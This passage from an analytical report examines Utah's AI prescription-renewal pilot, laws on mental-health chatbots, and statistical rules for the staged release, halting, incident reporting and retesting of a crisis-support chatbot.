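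The contract sets the random sample in the last phase at 5–10% of renewals each month. If physicians found no severe errors in the 250 renewals they check in advance, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the severe error rate at 1.2%. If the next 1,000 were also free of severe errors, the limit would fall to 0.24%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when the pilot was still in its first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company's 97% figure comes from sending the disagreements to a second physician and counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it. This can only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. The reviewers were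 Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent review.

In the other 28% of cases, the AI passed the request to a physician. Physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so would save time but could also increase the number of dangerous renewals approved.

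The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April. It had learned of the agreement only after the service went live, and it argued that each refill requires a new review of doses, side effects and interactions. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also objected that renewal often requires individual judgment. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist, unlike the AI, can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more of the blood-pressure drug lisinopril.

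State officials refused to suspend the pilot, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that it was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician reviewed every refill. That defense is reasonable for the first phase but doesn't cover the later ones, in which renewals go out before any physician sees them.

The May 2026 memorandum comes closest to using a human baseline. Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answered that this requirement would hold the AI to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a refill don't meet. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, telehealth doctors often lack earlier records, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval.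 The office also cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

This is a comparison with the care otherwise available, and the memorandum acknowledges its weaknesses. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them, while a full record matters most in chronic disease. The larger weakness is that the memorandum compares how much information each route has but gives no error rate for any of them. A doctor who skims a queue might make more or fewer severe errors than the AI.

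The office decided to recommend, but not require, access to records. It also set absolute limits. The agreement already excluded controlled substances, and the memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. Requests for three drugs that prevent blood clots would go to a physician if there was any sign of bleeding.

Utah went further in October 2026, approving pilots for first-time acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne service, run by Nolla Health, has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The new pilots could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). A first prescription is harder to judge than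 a renewal, because no clinician has already decided that the drug suits the patient.

### The FDA and laws on suicidal users

When the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorized any. The agency asked the committee what evidence it should require for a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with depression, and how to monitor the chatbot after release. The committee can only advise, and the meeting did not set an acceptable rate of missed suicidal crises.

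California's SB 243 and a similar New York law require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, California operators must also report how many referrals they made in the previous year. That number will be a poor measure of safety, because an operator whose chatbot overlooked half of its suicidal users would report fewer referrals. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy on its own.

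Utah's House Bill 452, from 2025, includes a human baseline. It gives the maker of a mental health chatbot a defense against some legal claims if the maker meets several conditions, including testing to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. The law doesn't specify which therapist to compare against, how to count errors or how large the test must be, and no one has measured how often therapists make severe errors in a crisis.

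| Program or law | What it asks for | Does it use a human baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| NHS safety standards | A record of hazards and how the organization reduced them | No |
| Utah's renewal pilot | Agreement with physicians and "clinical equivalency" | Partly, but with no measured human error rate |
| Utah's House Bill 452 | No greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist | Yes, but with no figure or method |
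| FDA committee meeting, 2025 | Advice on what evidence to require | None set |
| California and New York laws | A protocol for suicidal users | No |
| Illinois law | No therapy by AI alone | No |

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people an unsafe system can reach before anyone notices. The table gives a possible plan for the example service with a limit of 2% severe errors per crisis.

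| Stage | How it works | Exposure limit | Stop if there is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The chatbot drafts replies to real crises, but nobody sends them | 525 crises, with no one exposed | A 6th severe error |
| Full human review | A counselor approves each reply before it goes out | 250 crises | A 10th severe error in the drafts, or any never event |
| Sampled review | The chatbot replies alone, and reviewers read every crisis within a day and a random sample of other conversations | 1,000 crises | A 28th severe error, or any never event |
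| Wider use | As in the previous stage, for all users | 5,000 crises a year | A 28th severe error in any block of 1,000 crises, or any never event |

The first stage uses the earlier 525-crisis test, which puts the burden of proof on the chatbot. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 2% would fail about 95% of the time, and its owner would then have to improve it before going further.

Silent running can also show that a product adds nothing. In a similar test, UC Davis Health used the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, alongside its existing monitors. According to Scientific American, the hospital dropped it because its alerts had no clear advantage. A nurse there said the staff caught problems in the sickest patients much faster. For a chatbot, however, silent running has a serious limitation. The person in crisis answers the counselor's messages, so nobody learns how they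 would have answered the chatbot's.

While counselors review every draft, the owner should count the chatbot's errors before the counselors correct them. Otherwise, careful counselors could make a dangerous chatbot look safe, and its errors would appear only after the review ended.

Sampled review needs to concentrate on dangerous conversations. If the severe error rate were at the 2% limit, a random 10% of the first 1,000 crises would contain only about two severe errors, too few to judge the system by. Reviewers can read every crisis, because the service has about 14 a day, which would take a little over two hours at ten minutes each. They read a random sample of the other conversations to find crises that the chatbot failed to recognize.

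### How many errors should halt the service

At a rate of 2%, we would expect 20 severe errors in the first 1,000 crises, but chance alone could easily produce 15 or 25. If errors are independent, the probability of at least *c* errors is

P(X ≥ c) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = c to 1,000

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k crises go wrong. For *c* = 28, the probability is about 5%. A rule that halts the service at the 28th severe error would therefore wrongly stop a chatbot that is exactly at the limit about once in 20 trials. A stricter owner could halt it as soon as the count exceeded the expected 20.

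| True severe-error rate | Chance of a halt at 28 errors | Chance of a halt at 21 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost none | 0.15% |
| 1.5% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 2% | 5% | 44% |
| 3% | 67% | 97% |
| 4% | 98% | Almost certain |

The 28-error rule almost never stops a chatbot that is well within the limit, but it fails to stop one with a 3% rate a third of the time. The better rule depends on what care people would get during a halt. Suppose the owner wrongly halts a chatbot with a 2% rate for a month, in which about 417 people have a crisis. If all of them reach an average counselor, the halt causes about two extra severe errors, so the 21-error rule is a precaution that does little harm. If they have only the care otherwise available, the halt causes about 46 extra failures. In that case the 28-error rule is better, and the owner should respond to a halt by returning to full human review if it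 can find the staff, since switching the chatbot off would leave many people with nobody.

The owner should stop the chatbot at the 28th error without waiting for the thousandth crisis. A chatbot that failed in 10% of crises would reach that number after about 280 crises, or 20 days. An extra check after 100 crises, halting the chatbot if it had made at least seven errors, would catch such a chatbot 88% of the time within about a week. It would stop a chatbot that failed in 2% of crises only 0.4% of the time.

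Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. The service handles five blocks of 1,000 crises a year, so a chatbot exactly at the limit has about a 23% chance of being halted by the 28-error rule at least once in a year. The owner should plan for some false alarms, because a team that has just restarted a safe service after one may be tempted to explain away the next alarm.

The rule must also count confirmed errors rather than flags. If graders wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations, as in the earlier example, a chatbot at the limit would be flagged about 30 times in 1,000 crises. A rule that counted flags would halt it about two-thirds of the time.

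### Incidents that nobody reports

Doctronic must tell the state about any complaint and about any adverse health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents from the company or the public. This is weak evidence of safety, because a patient who has a stroke after a bad prescription renewal may never connect the two.

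A crisis service would hear even less. Suppose each of the example service's 100 severe errors a year has a 5% chance of causing a death, and the owner learns of one death in five. The errors would cause about five deaths a year, but the owner would hear of about one, which could look like an isolated tragedy. To find the rest, the owner would have to contact a random sample of users afterwards, with their consent, and check death records where the law allows it.

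Reports should also cover errors that did no harm, such as a dangerous draft that a counselor stopped. The FDA's reporting rules for medical devices include malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they recurred. But these rules apply only to products the agency regulates as devices, so the makers of many chatbots don't have to report such malfunctions.

Good records also matter in court. Berz argues that judges may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controls. An owner who deletes conversations after a week would save storage costs but might lose the evidence needed to defend or fix the chatbot.

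### Retesting after an update

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If Doctronic tunes its system to approve more renewals, the earlier agreement rates will describe a more cautious product than the one in use. Changing the underlying model, the instructions or the list of permitted drugs can also make earlier results outdated. If another company supplies the model, the chatbot's owner may not know that it has changed, so the contract should fix the version and require notice before any change.

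Having to restart silent running after every small correction would discourage owners from making corrections. As a compromise, the FDA lets makers of AI devices describe planned changes and how they will test them in advance, then make those changes without a new application. For the example service, the owner could rerun thousands of written crises overnight on the new version, then release it to 5% of users.

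This small release is the best protection against a common-cause failure. Suppose the rule is to withdraw an update if it makes three severe errors in its first 20 crises. If an update made the chatbot fail in every crisis, the owner would withdraw it after three errors, in about four days. A full release would produce about 60 errors in that time. The rule would wrongly withdraw a version with a 2% error rate only 0.7% of the time. It can't detect a modest deterioration, so the owner still needs the longer count.

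### Measuring people as well

The human baseline also changes. The Veterans Crisis Line seems to have improved since 2023, so a chatbot that narrowly outperformed its counselors then might do worse than its counselors now.

AI can also make people worse at their work. Froomkin and colleagues warn that once AI takes over a specialty, fewer physicians will train in it. That would leave fewer human diagnoses for building later systems and fewer experts able to notice when the AI is wrong. A chatbot could come to look safer than counselors only because the counselors had lost practice.

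The example service could send a random 10% of its crises to counselors, provided enough of them are on duty, and grade the counselors and the chatbot in the same way. If the counselors handled 500 crises a year and made errors in 2.5% of them, the first year's result would only place their true error rate between about 1% and 4%. That range is too wide to decide a close comparison, but the result would reveal a collapse in quality. Handling these crises would also keep some counselors in practice in case the chatbot has to be switched off. If the counselors' error rate falls, the chatbot should have to meet the lower rate. If it rises because the chatbot has taken most of their work, the owner should keep using the rate from before release.
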